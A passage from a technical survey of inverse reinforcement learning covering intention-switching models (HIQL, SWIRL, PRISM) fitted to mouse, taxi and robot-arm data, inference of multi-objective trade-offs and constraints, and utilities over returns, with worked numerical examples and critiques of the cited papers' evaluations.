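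Estimating a separate switching probability for every state takes a lot of data, so Nguyen and colleagues can also predict it from the state's features. With two intentions, the probability of keeping the current one is 1 / (1 + exp(−ω·φ)), where φ lists the features and ω their weights. In one simulation, an agent on its way to a destination gave up with probability 0.27 whenever it met a barrier. They removed every demonstration that passed through one particular barrier square. The model still estimated the switching probability there accurately, because it had learned the effect of barriers from the other squares.

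They also applied the model to 59 taxi trips in Singapore with the same start and destination, using the taxi's speed as the feature. One intention was to drive straight to the destination, and the other was to detour along certain roads. Drivers with the first intention almost never changed it. Drivers on a detour tended to continue it at low speeds and abandon it at high speeds. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed a third intention, it was similar to one of the other two. The model fitted the trips better than grouping whole trips did. However, the score was calculated on all 59 trips, including those used for fitting, so some of the improvement may come from the extra parameters.

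**Rewards that use recent history.** *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines place-dependent switching with rewards that depend on the last few states. Its method, SWIRL, uses the same forward-backward algorithm, with a switching matrix for each state. Because the port gives water only once in 90 seconds, a mouse that has just arrived should value the port more than one that is already there. A reward that depends only on current location would be the same for both mice.

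Ke and colleagues cut the raw recordings into 238 segments of 500 steps, without selecting similar runs. They fitted four versions of the model to 80 percent of the segments and tested them on the rest. The versions differed in whether the switching probabilities depended on location and whether the reward depended on one location or two. The simplest version corresponds to HIQL, and the version that adds only location-dependent switching corresponds to Nguyen and colleagues' model.

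The full version predicted the held-out segments best. With three intentions, it found a water map, a home map and an explore map. Water intervals usually ended at the port, and home intervals at or near the entrance. The other versions switched rapidly between intentions, and some of their water intervals included no visit to the port. Adding a fourth intention only split the explore map into two similar maps. Rewards based on three or four locations improved the predictions further but hardly changed where the intervals began and ended.

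In a second data set, researchers recorded the movements of mice wandering around an empty arena, along with their levels of dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses to signal reward. Ke and colleagues fitted five intentions to the movements alone, so the dopamine levels provide a partial independent check on the recovered rewards. The correlation between recovered reward and dopamine was 0.48 and 0.40 for two of the intentions, but only between 0.04 and 0.27 for the other three.

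### A recurrent network as the switching rule

Fatigue and frustration may build up over many steps, which neither a Markov chain nor a short window of past locations can represent. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM) replaces the switching matrix with a small recurrent neural network. The network goes through the demonstration one step at a time, updates a running summary, and outputs a weight f_t(k) for each intention. The responsibilities are then

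z_t(k) = f_t(k) π_k(a_t | s_t) / Σ_j f_t(j) π_j(a_t | s_t).

The M step trains the network to reproduce these responsibilities and uses the same solver as HIQL to refit each reward to the weighted steps. PRISM has no backward pass, so a later step cannot correct the label of an earlier one. In the corridor example, the third step would not affect the responsibilities for the second.

On the same 238 segments, PRISM with three intentions also found water, home and explore. Its average held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 and SWIRL's was −0.73, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48 for each observed action.

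| Method | Recordings | What a change of intention depends on | Intentions found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIRL | 200 similar runs of about 20 steps | time since the start of the run | water, home |
| HIQL | the same 200 runs | the current intention | thirsty, tired |
| Nguyen and colleagues' model, fitted by Ke and colleagues | 238 segments of 500 steps | the current intention and the location | three, with many rapid switches |
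| SWIRL | the same 238 segments | the current intention and the location | water, home, explore |
| PRISM | the same 238 segments | all steps so far, including the current action | water, home, explore |

The explore intention appeared in the thirsty mice only when researchers used the unselected recordings. Selecting similar runs had probably removed most of the exploring.

PRISM's advantage over SWIRL may not reflect better prediction. In the labyrinth test, PRISM's network receives the current state and action as input at each step, so its input includes the action that the model is supposed to predict. SWIRL's score comes from the forward pass, which predicts each action without using that action as input.

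The paper gives no formula for its test log-likelihood. If the score for a step is the logarithm of Σ_k f_t(k) π_k(a_t | s_t), as the formula for the responsibilities suggests, it is highest when the network puts all its weight on the intention most likely to take the observed action. In the corridor, the network could put all its weight on "thirsty" for every step towards the water and on "tired" for every step towards home. Each observed action would get a probability of 0.9, even if the mouse moved at random. These probabilities would not be a valid prediction, because those of the two possible moves would add up to 1.8. The score would be −0.11 per step, but a valid prediction of a random mouse can average at most log 0.5 = −0.69.

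Two penalties on changes in the network's output limit this in the labyrinth by discouraging the network from changing its weights at every step. The paper also reports that, in preliminary tests, a variant whose switching probabilities depend only on the previous step had a comparable log-likelihood but less interpretable rewards. The advantage may therefore be partly real. To find out, researchers could give the network the current state and only the earlier actions, then recompute the score.

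This problem also affects the choice of how many intentions to use. In the labyrinth, the held-out log-likelihood rose from −0.87 with one intention to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. The additional intentions could reflect real goals, but they also give the network more policies to choose from after it receives the action.

### Frustration and robot arms

The frustration gridworld is a simulated test in which the true intentions are known. An agent on a five-by-five grid either heads for a goal in one corner or gives up and heads for the opposite corner. A hidden counter records how many times the agent has encountered a barrier since its last switch between these intentions, and the probability of switching again is 0.15 times that count, up to 0.9. A Markov chain cannot represent this rule because it does not keep count of the encounters.

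PRISM's responsibilities followed the counter and changed sharply after repeated encounters. It also had the highest test log-likelihood, with HIQL close behind, but the network may again have benefited from receiving the current action. The recovered rewards are a better test because the researchers could compare state values under the learned and true rewards.

| Method | Error for the "goal" intention | Error for the "abandon" intention |
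| --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Single reward, same solver | 2.06 | 6.74 |

The paper's text states that PRISM had the lowest error for both intentions, but its results show that the single reward had a lower error for "goal". For "abandon", PRISM's lead over HIQL is only slightly larger than the variation between test runs. Keeping count therefore improved the rewards only a little, even in a task designed to require it.

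**Manipulation by a robot arm.** PRISM's last test used BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people controlling a robot arm remotely. A pretrained vision network turned each camera image into a vector, and clustering reduced the images to 2,048 states and the movements to 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that the researchers named approach or depart, grasp, carry and idle. The boundaries between phases were sharp and similar across objects and settings.

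The log-likelihood kept rising up to six intentions, the largest number tested, but the researchers chose four because the phases became too short to interpret with five or more. They used no switching penalties here, and the network again received the current action. A command to close the gripper may be enough to label a step as "grasp", so these phases could be groups of similar movements rather than different goals. Comparing them with a simple clustering of the actions would help distinguish these possibilities.

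### Switching rule or reward

Any model that combines rewards with a switching rule can explain the same behaviour in more than one way. Suppose the mouse turns left, right, then left to reach the water port. A reward at the port explains all three turns. Two other rewards, one for turning left and one for turning right, explain them equally well if the switching rule can choose between them by location. In general, with one intention per action, a switching rule that depends on the state can reproduce any policy almost exactly, and the rewards then contain no information about what the mouse wants.

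A good fit in the original labyrinth cannot distinguish the two explanations, but an experimenter could test them by moving the port and letting the mouse learn where it is. If the reward is at the port, the mouse should take the new route. If the mouse instead has rewards for turning and a switching rule tied to the old locations, it should keep making the old turns.

A reward that depends on more than the current location can also make switches unnecessary. When Ke and colleagues let the reward depend on the previous location too, most of the rapid switches disappeared. In the full model's explore map, which is scaled from 0 to 1, a mouse already at the port gets 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while a mouse arriving from elsewhere gets 0.7. A mouse can therefore visit the port and leave without a change of intention. A single reward that depends on the whole history could replace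 switching entirely, as it could for a mixture of demonstrators.

Predictions on held-out data help to choose between the two explanations when one generalises better than the other. Ke and colleagues suggest using the versions of SWIRL to test hypotheses about switching and history. In the empty arena, adding the previous state to the reward made the predictions worse, so they preferred the simpler reward. They suspect the predictions got worse partly because they had merged repeated behaviours when preparing the data, which made the time between steps vary.

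Sometimes the data support more than one number of intentions, and the researchers choose the one they can interpret. Zhu and colleagues also studied mice choosing between two water spouts, only one of which worked at a time. Two and three intentions were both reasonable according to the information criterion, and they chose three. In one of these, "exploration", the mouse always picks the opposite of its last choice. This intention usually appeared for a few trials after the water moved to the other spout. The state already included the last three choices and their outcomes, so a single reward function could also have represented part of this pattern.

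The assumed frequency of switches also affects where the boundaries fall. Suppose the mouse in the corridor runs towards the water, takes a few steps back towards home, and then continues to the water. Labelling the steps back as "tired" makes each of them nine times as probable, but requires two switches. If the mouse keeps its intention with probability 0.9, each switch is a ninth as probable as staying, so the steps back count as a separate interval only if there are at least three of them. If that probability is 0.99, each switch is 99 times less probable than staying, and at least five steps are needed. A trip back of three or four steps is therefore labelled as a change of intention under the first assumption, but as a series of mistakes under the second.

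HIQL and SWIRL estimate the switching probabilities from the data, so the analyst does not have to set a penalty for switching, although EM can still end in a poor solution. In PRISM, the analyst sets the two penalties by hand. The paper shows that the boundaries in the labyrinth change with the penalties, and that the boundaries line up with visits to the port and the entrance when both penalties are used. This alignment is useful evidence only if the researchers did not choose the penalties to produce it.

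Even with a known switching probability, some boundaries between intentions remain uncertain. If two intentions give the same probability to every action along a stretch of corridor, a switch could have happened anywhere on it. The responsibilities show this uncertainty, but a chart that assigns each step to its most likely intention does not.

**Planning for the next goal.** All the methods with goal maps or switching also assume that the demonstrator plans as if its current reward would last forever. In these models, a thirsty mouse choosing a route to water doesn't take into account that it will soon want to go home. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable when switches depend on conditions that the demonstrator discovers only on arrival, such as the speed of traffic. It is less plausible for a mouse that makes the same round trip a hundred times. If the mouse does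 plan ahead, the inferred water map will include part of the mouse's interest in home, so it will be misleading in a labyrinth where the way home is different.

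## Recovering the trade-off between objectives pursued together

Sometimes the analyst knows what a demonstrator cares about and can measure it, but doesn't know how the demonstrator trades one objective against another. Suppose a driver can take a fast route with speed and safety scores of (10, 0), a safe route with (0, 10) or a balanced route with (7, 7). Under the simplest rule, the driver gives speed a weight w and safety a weight 1 − w, and picks the route with the highest weighted total.

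### A region of weights instead of a point

The three totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 7, so a driver who takes the balanced route has a w between 0.3 and 0.7. If the driver always picks the best route, observing the same choice repeatedly does not narrow this range, but adding a new option can. Suppose a fourth route opens with scores of (9, 4). Its total is 4 + 5w, which is more than 7 if w is above 0.6. If the driver stays on the balanced route, w is between 0.3 and 0.6; if the driver switches, it is between 0.6 and 0.7. A soft-optimal driver would reveal more, because the frequencies of all three original routes would determine both weights.

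In a sequential problem, policies replace routes and expected returns replace scores. With finitely many policies, each is best in its own, possibly empty, region of weights. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Demonstration-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the corners of these regions, called corner weights, to find which weights suit each demonstration in a set. This requires only the demonstrations' returns, but the regions can be too large because undemonstrated policies cannot narrow them.

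An older method, convex hull value iteration, computes the value of every action for all weights at once. It then finds the weights under which each observed action was best and keeps those that all the actions have in common. One mistake by the demonstrator can leave no weights at all. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method that tolerates mistakes, dynamic-weight preference inference:

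1. Train an agent that can act on any weights from a fine grid.
2. Run the agent with each set of weights and record its total for each objective. In half of the runs, the agent picks at random among its few best actions, with probabilities based on their values.
3. Train a neural network to predict the weights from the totals, by minimising the squared error.
4. Give the network the demonstrator's totals.

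If several weights lead to the same totals, a network trained this way learns to return their average. For the balanced route and an evenly spaced grid, that is 0.5. This answer lies in the correct region, but its position within the region depends on the grid, not the driver. The paper's correctness proof does not address this problem, because it relies on a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, and here the totals do not determine a single weight.

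Lu and colleagues tested their method in Convex Deep Sea Treasure, where an agent loses a point per step until it reaches one of ten treasures. They counted an inference as correct if the inferred weights fell in the same region as the true weights. Their method inferred the weights correctly every time. Two earlier methods, which train a new agent for each candidate set of weights, did well on the treasures with the largest regions and worse on those with small ones. The new method also took 88 to 95 percent less time.

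In a second environment, an agent collected items near a road while pursuing five objectives, including saving time and avoiding collisions. Lu and colleagues compared the returns produced by the inferred and true weights, because a tiny error in a weight can change the policy completely. The new method's error in returns was 95 percent lower than that of the better earlier method. In a third environment, a competitive agent had a negative weight on another agent's success, and the new method recovered the negative sign.

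These tests favoured the new method, because the same simulated agent supplied both the training data and the demonstrations, with the same share of imperfect runs. The network also received averages over 100 demonstrations for each set of weights. Human mistakes may be quite different from the simulated agent's, and few people will give 100 demonstrations. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) trains a policy that takes the weights as an input, then searches for the weights that make the demonstrated actions most probable, so it does not need a network to predict them.

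### Choosing among too many options to list

A manager who draws up work shifts balances vacation requests, workload and training. The number of possible schedules is enormous, so a method that sums over all of them is impractical. A program can still find the best schedule for given weights, and Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning needs only that. Kitaoka and Eto (2023), in *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization*, analyse a version that minimises

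F(w) = average over n of [ w·a(w, s_n) − w·a_n ],

where w now lists the weights on all the objectives, a_n lists the scores of the expert's schedule in situation s_n, and a(w, s_n) lists those of the best schedule under w. F measures how much the expert seems to lose, judged by the weights w. It is zero exactly when every observed schedule is optimal under w.

In each round, the algorithm finds the best schedules under the current weights and subtracts the expert's average scores from the average scores of those schedules. It then subtracts a small multiple of this difference from the weights and replaces the result with the nearest weights that are nonnegative and sum to 1. Without this last step, the algorithm could make F zero by setting every weight to zero.

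Suppose the driver takes the balanced (7, 7) route and the algorithm starts with weights of 0.9 on speed and 0.1 on safety. The fast route is best under these weights, with a total of 9 against 7. The difference in scores is (3, −7), so a step of size 0.05 gives (0.75, 0.45), and the nearest weights that sum to 1 are (0.65, 0.35). The balanced route is now best, so F is zero and the algorithm stops. From another starting point, it would stop at different weights in the same region.

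Kitaoka and Eto prove that F is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the steps shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit, the lowest value of F found so far comes within any chosen distance of the minimum after finitely many rounds. Kitaoka and Eto leave open whether the learner ends up imitating the expert. They also note that their version swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum in the original formulation, and that the two versions may not be equivalent.

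Kitaoka (2024), in *Exact Solution to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization of MILPs in Finite Time*, closes part of this gap. If the expert was exactly optimal for some weights, then for almost all such weights the algorithm reaches F = 0 and reproduces the observed choices in finitely many rounds. The proof relies on the correct weights filling a region with an interior, which a sequence of small steps can reach. This also means that the data do not identify a unique set of weights. *Explicit Iteration Complexity of Exact Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Integer Linear Programs* (2026) gives the number of rounds as an explicit function of the problem size.

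Suppose instead that the driver is imperfect and takes a fourth route scoring (6, 5), which is worse than (7, 7) on both counts. No weights make F zero, and F is lowest at w = 0.7, where the balanced route ties with the fast one. Minimizing F therefore gives a slightly careless driver the weights of someone who is almost willing to give up safety altogether.

*Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) replaces the driver's route in F with the best available route that scores at least as well on every objective. The new loss is zero for every w between 0.3 and 0.7. In 14 of 15 comparisons on synthetic and real data, it led to solutions with smaller shortfalls from the observed choices on individual objectives. This is useful for a program that should do better than the demonstrator, but less useful for explaining the demonstrator, since it treats every avoidable loss on an objective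 as a mistake.

### When no weights fit

If roadworks reduce the balanced route's scores to (4, 4), we have the three routes from the start of the report, where no weighted sum with positive weights explained taking the balanced one. In general, a balanced route scoring (m, m) is best for w between 1 − m/10 and m/10. This region shrinks to a point at m = 5 and is empty below that.

A driver who values the product of speed and safety on each trip will still take the (4, 4) route, because it gives 16 and each of the others gives 0. Given this choice, Kitaoka and Eto's algorithm converges as expected, to w = 0.5 and F = 1, but with these weights the fast and safe routes are both better than the balanced one. The algorithm fails to imitate the driver because the driver's choice is not optimal for any weights. The 2026 loss does not help either, since no other route is at least as good as (4,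 4) on both objectives.

A linear method that allows negative weights can hide the problem, because it can fit the choice perfectly with a reward under which the driver dislikes both speed and safety. For example, if both weights are −1, the totals are −10, −10 and −8, and the balanced route is best. But if the (7, 7) route reopened alongside the (4, 4) one, this reward would predict that the driver avoids it.

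A more sensible remedy is a combination rule with a parameter for its shape. One option is

u(x, y) = (½x^p + ½y^p)^(1/p),

where x and y are the two scores. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it ranks routes by their product, and for very negative p it approaches the lower of the two scores. A driver who prefers (4, 4) to both extremes has a p below about 0.76. The result is again a region, and further choices can narrow it. Between (4, 4) and (3, 9), for example, a driver who values the product takes (3, 9), for 27 against 16, while one who cares only about the lower score stays with (4, 4).

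### Single trips and long-run averages

The driver's choice also depends on whether the product applies to each trip or to the average over many trips. A driver who alternates between the fast and safe routes has average scores of (5, 5). The product of these averages is 25, higher than the 16 from always taking the balanced route, even though the product for each of the alternating driver's trips is 0. A commuter who has to arrive on time and unharmed each day cares about the product per trip, while a fleet manager who reports monthly averages may care about the product of the averages.

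Researchers call the per-trip version "expected scalarised returns" and the other "scalarised expected returns". Lu and colleagues' definition is the second kind, since it applies the utility to the expected returns, as for the fleet manager. The two versions always agree when the weights are linear, so the choice between them matters only when an analyst uses a nonlinear rule. In the per-trip version, the value of the next step depends on what the driver has already collected during the trip, so this version needs the methods for history-dependent rewards.

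A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three routes in the example are on the front, because the fast and safe routes are each better than the balanced route on one objective and worse on the other. The convex coverage set contains only the policies that are best for some choice of weights, which here are the fast and safe routes.

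If the driver can alternate between routes and only average scores matter, the possible outcomes are all the weighted averages of the three routes' scores, known as their convex hull. The hull's outer edge is the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The balanced route lies inside this edge and is no longer on the front, because splitting trips equally between the other two routes gives (5, 5), which is better on both objectives. With w = 0.5, every point on the edge has the same weighted total, so equal weights are consistent with an equal split but do not favour it over always taking the fast route, while maximising the product of the two averages does.

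The "convex" in Convex Deep Sea Treasure means that every policy on its Pareto front is optimal for some linear weighting of the objectives, so the perfect score on it does not show how weight inference performs when the demonstrator takes a route like (4, 4).

### Hard limits

A driver who refuses any score below 3 also takes the (4, 4) route, and may otherwise trade speed for safety at a fixed rate. A simple reward with a hard limit can describe such a driver better than a complicated reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers limits that everyone shares and weights that differ between groups.

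The method gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, except for paths through a forbidden state, which get zero probability. It uses expectation-maximisation to sort demonstrations into groups and fit their weights, as in the earlier methods for a known number of intentions. After each weight update, it forbids one of the states that no demonstration visited, choosing the one whose removal raises the likelihood most. It repeats this until the gain in likelihood falls below a threshold.

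The likelihood rises because forbidding a state leaves more probability for the remaining paths. If 20 percent of the predicted paths went through the state, the log-probability of every demonstration rises by −log 0.8 = 0.22. Forbidding an unvisited state never lowers the likelihood, so without the threshold the method would forbid every state the demonstrations happened to miss.

Shah and colleagues tested this on small grids with grass, rocks and forbidden water. Ten demonstrations came from an agent that liked grass and ten from one that liked rocks. On a five-by-five grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two methods that assume one kind of demonstrator. The method correctly inferred that the water was forbidden, but it also inferred that some harmless squares neither agent had visited were forbidden.

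Modelling two groups was probably not the reason for the lower error. When Shah and colleagues ran their method on mixed demonstrations, the constraint error was 0.0267 with one group and 0.0233 with two, a difference much smaller than the standard deviations, which were above 0.03. The average log-likelihood per demonstration improved only from −203.73 to −203.70.

The method also forbids states, whereas the driver's limit applies to a route's score. It could explain the driver's choice by forbidding the roads on the fast and safe routes, but this would not carry over to a new map, where the driver would refuse any route with a safety score of 2. It cannot represent a soft limit either, such as a speed limit that drivers occasionally break. It also requires knowing the number of groups in advance, though Shah and colleagues suggest using a Dirichlet process instead.

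### Asking for comparisons

Someone who always takes the balanced route never shows which extreme they would prefer if that route closed, but an analyst can ask them. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) study answers to questions of the form "which of these two outcomes is better?" They assume that the log-odds of preferring outcome i to outcome j are proportional to w·(V_i − V_j), where V_i lists the returns of outcome i on each objective.

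The weights are then identifiable if the differences between the compared outcomes span all the objectives. For example, if the two outcomes in every pair have the same safety score, the answers contain no information about the weight on safety. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives and to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error requires four times as many comparisons.

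This model is still linear, but comparisons can quickly show where it fails. For weights a on speed and b on safety, the log-odds of preferring (4, 4) to the fast route are proportional to 4b − 6a, and to the safe route 4a − 6b. Their sum is −2(a + b), so both can be positive only if at least one weight is negative. A person who usually prefers (4, 4) in both comparisons therefore does not trade speed for safety at a fixed rate.

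Other recent work learns the objectives themselves from comparisons, for cases where nobody can write down a score for an objective such as safety. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each question comes with a stated set of weights, and the answer is the outcome that is better under those weights. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *LEMUR* that the weights need to vary. If someone always weighs speed and safety equally, a speed reward of 3 and a safety reward of 1 lead to the same answers as a speed reward of 1 and a safety reward of 3, because only the sum matters. They therefore ask each teacher to judge under slightly different weights each time.

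People may not be able to judge as if an objective had a specific weight. Lu and colleagues argue that a portfolio manager who cares more about profit than risk would find it hard to say whether the weight should be 0.7 or 0.8, and judging as if it were 0.75 seems no easier. LEMUR also produces a range of policies for each user to choose from, rather than learning how to trade one teacher's wishes against another's.

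Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, do not state any weights. A person can answer that the first outcome is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. Researchers have often discarded this last kind of answer, but it shows that the objectives conflict. Let δ be the difference between the two outcomes on each of d objectives. The model gives each answer a score and a probability proportional to the exponential of that score:

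| Answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| First is better | half the sum of δ |
| Second is better | minus half the sum of δ |
| Equally good | α |
| Incomparable | γ√d × (standard deviation of δ) + β |

The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. If α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, a person comparing (7, 7) with (4, 4), where δ = (3, 3), answers "first is better" with a probability of 84 percent, and a person comparing (10, 0) with (4, 4), where δ = (6, −4), answers "incomparable" with a probability of 86 percent.

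Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes the model harder to fit. That answer should be likely for δ = (6, −4) and (−6, 4) but not for their midpoint, (0, 0), so its loss should be low at both ends and high in the middle, which is impossible for a convex loss. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats the four answers sensibly has a convex loss, so the search can end in a poor local optimum. "Incomparable" also doesn't show which route the person would take if they had to choose, so recovering the trade-off still requires some forced choices.

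### Telling a nonlinear trade-off, a limit and a mixture apart

A mixture of drivers with different linear weights can look balanced on average, so their individual choices are more informative than the average. When all three routes are open, a soft-optimal driver with nonnegative weights on speed and safety takes the (4, 4) route at most a third of the time, and the same limit holds for any mixture of such drivers. If more than a third of trips use that route, and this is not just chance in a small sample, such weights don't explain the choices.

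Choices from other sets of routes can distinguish between the remaining explanations. The table shows what each kind of driver does if they never make mistakes.

| Routes offered | Values the product on each trip | Refuses scores below 3, otherwise equal weights | Two linear groups, with speed weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | one group (10, 0), the other (0, 10) |
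| (4, 4) or (2, 30) | (2, 30) | (4, 4) | both groups (2, 30) |
| (7, 7) or (4, 11) | (7, 7) | (4, 11) | one group (7, 7), the other (4, 11) |

To test for a limit, the analyst should offer the driver more and more of one objective in exchange for crossing the limit. A driver with a limit keeps refusing, while one with a trade-off eventually accepts. But refusing (2, 30) is also consistent with a very steep penalty on low speed, and each further refusal only means that any such penalty must be steeper. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include such extreme offers, so asking drivers to compare hypothetical routes is more practical.

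The data also need to record who made each choice. A driver who values the product of long-run averages alternates between the fast and safe routes, so without names this driver's trips look like those of two people with opposite weights. With names, the analyst can see whether individual drivers switch. If they do, the order of the trips helps distinguish a driver who alternates deliberately from a soft-optimal driver with equal weights, who picks a route at random and will sometimes take the same one several days in a row.

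Finally, the balanced route may have an unmeasured advantage, such as scenery. A linear reward on speed, safety and scenery can then explain why drivers take it. The analyst can test this explanation by offering another route with scores of (4, 4) and no view. Drivers who value the product of the two scores, or who refuse low scores, should still prefer this new route to the two extremes, but drivers who took the original route for its scenery should not.

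## Recovering rewards that depend on the history of the episode

A gambler who values the square root of the money in hand chooses between a sure 50 and a bet with an even chance of 150 or nothing. If the gambler has won nothing so far, the sure option is worth √50 = 7.07 and the bet is worth ½√150 = 6.12, so the gambler takes the 50. If the gambler has already won 1,000, the sure option is worth √1,050 = 32.40 and the bet is worth ½(√1,150 + √1,000) = 32.77, so the gambler takes the bet.

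As with the earlier bet, an ordinary reward that depends on the table and the option chosen can explain both choices only if it makes the two options equally good. A soft-optimal model would fit the overall frequency of each choice and treat the effect of the winnings as noise.

### Tasks that ordinary rewards cannot express

The problem extends beyond this gamble. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider two rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and whose returns rank all sequences of states and actions in the same order. They prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The square root of a return gives the same ranking as the return but is not a multiple of it plus a constant, so it cannot be the return of any reward that depends only on the current state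 and action. The same is true of the logarithmic, exponential and quadratic utilities that economists use to model risk aversion.

The proof covers all sequences, including those the environment rules out. Skalse and Abate point out that the result can fail in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state. Each state then corresponds to a single history, so an ordinary reward can reproduce any transformation of the return. The gambler's choices would fit an ordinary reward if "at the table with nothing" and "at the table with 1,000" were separate states. But constructing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in a different one.

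These results also depend on what it means to express a task. The weaker standard is that the reward makes the desired policy optimal, which an ordinary reward can do for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because programs rarely find the best policy in a complex environment and the reward then has to compare imperfect ones. By this stricter standard, an ordinary reward can express a trade-off between several objectives only if the trade-off is a weighted sum. The gambler's policy doesn't meet even the weaker standard, because the gambler takes different actions in the same state.

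Another kind of task depends on what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as this instruction. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward does so in every environment, except where the condition makes no real difference. Suppose a demonstrator avoids a room because its door locks behind them. A learner that recovers an ordinary reward would explain this with a penalty on the room. In another building, where the door opens from both sides, the demonstrator would go in, but the learner would still predict that they stay out.

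### A utility applied to the return

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with the same payoffs as the gamble above. They assume that the demonstrator chooses the policy that maximises

E[ U( Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ) ],

where r describes the task and the utility U describes the attitude to risk. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, there is no discounting, and U is continuous and strictly increasing. To fix the scale, they set U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H, where H is the number of steps. A linear U gives the classic model. A concave U, such as the square root, usually describes someone who avoids risk, and a convex U someone who seeks it. If every action has a certain outcome, U has no effect on behaviour, because the sequence with the highest return also has the highest utility. Demonstrations in a deterministic gridworld therefore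 contain no information about risk.

The best policy depends on the past only through the total reward so far, y. Adding y to the state therefore turns the problem back into an ordinary decision problem, with states (s, y). Each step adds its reward to y, and the agent receives a single reward, U(y), at the end of the episode.

The shape of U determines how winnings change the choice. In the gamble above, the square-root gambler switches to the risky option once the winnings exceed 6.25. A gambler who values the logarithm of the winnings switches at 50. With the exponential utility 1 − e^(−αy), where α is positive, the gambler never switches, because winnings multiply the expected value of e^(−αy) by the same factor for both options. A risk-averse person's choices may therefore not depend on history.

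Lazzati and Metelli assume the reward is known, for example because it is money, and infer only the utility. The feasible set contains every utility that makes the observed policy optimal. The gambler's two choices give two conditions, U(50) ≥ ½U(150) and ½(U(1,000) + U(1,150)) ≥ U(1,050), and many utilities besides the square root satisfy both.

### Why one environment is not enough

Lazzati and Metelli construct cases in which two utilities fit the same behaviour but lead to different conclusions. In one of them, option 1 gives a return of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability, and option 2 gives 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. The demonstrator takes option 1. Both of these utilities are feasible:

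| Return | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First utility | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
| Second utility | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

In a new environment, option 2 gives 1 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.60 under either utility. Option 1 is still worth 0.51 under the first utility and 0.75 under the second. A demonstrator with the first utility would therefore change to option 2, while one with the second would stay with option 1.

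Imitation can fail even in the original environment. Suppose the demonstrator chooses a sure return of 0.5 over a 9 percent chance of a return of 1. One feasible utility values 0.5 at 0.1 and 1 at 1.11, so the two options tie, and a program that maximises this utility might take the gamble. Another feasible utility values them at 1.099 and 1.1. If the second is the demonstrator's true utility, taking the gamble loses 1.0 of the available 1.099 in expected utility. Evaluation has the same problem, because if a demonstrator always chooses a sure return of 2 when 1 is also available, a return of 1 could be worth 0.1 to them or 1.1.

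More environments help, as they do with ordinary rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that an observer can determine U completely from all the optimal policies in every possible environment with at least three states, two actions and two steps. The proof looks for points of indifference. Suppose H = 2 and the true utility is U(y) = √(2y). The observer offers a sure return of 1.5 against a gamble that gives 2 with probability q and 1 otherwise, and raises q until both options are optimal, which happens at q = 0.543. Two similar comparisons give two more equations:

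- U(1.5) = 0.543 × 2 + 0.457 U(1)
- U(1) = 0.566 U(1.5) + 0.434 U(0.5)
- U(0.5) = 0.707 U(1)

The solution is U(1) = 1.41, the correct value. Further gambles give the utility of every other return. Real demonstrations rarely show exact indifference, and no one can observe every environment, so observing a few environments only narrows the feasible set.

### Checking a utility and finding one

Lazzati and Metelli give one algorithm that checks a proposed utility and another that finds one. Both first sample every action in every state to estimate the transition probabilities. They also round rewards to multiples of a small number, because the number of possible totals can otherwise grow exponentially with the number of steps. With five steps and rewards rounded to multiples of 0.01, there are at most 501 possible totals.

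The first algorithm, CATY-UL, takes a utility and a tolerance, and does the following:

1. In each environment, estimate the distribution of the demonstrator's returns and calculate its average utility.
2. Plan on the enlarged state to find the highest average utility that any policy could reach.
3. Subtract the first number from the second, and add up these shortfalls over all environments.
4. Accept the utility if the sum is within the tolerance.

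TRACTOR-UL starts from a guess and searches for a utility with a small total shortfall:

1. In each environment, find the best policy under the current utility and simulate it many times to get its distribution of returns.
2. Subtract the demonstrator's distribution from this one, and add up the differences over the environments.
3. Subtract a multiple of the result from the current utility, so that returns the demonstrator gets more often become more valuable.
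4. Replace the result with the nearest utility that never decreases, is not too steep and has the correct values at both ends.
5. Repeat, and return the average of the utilities from all rounds.

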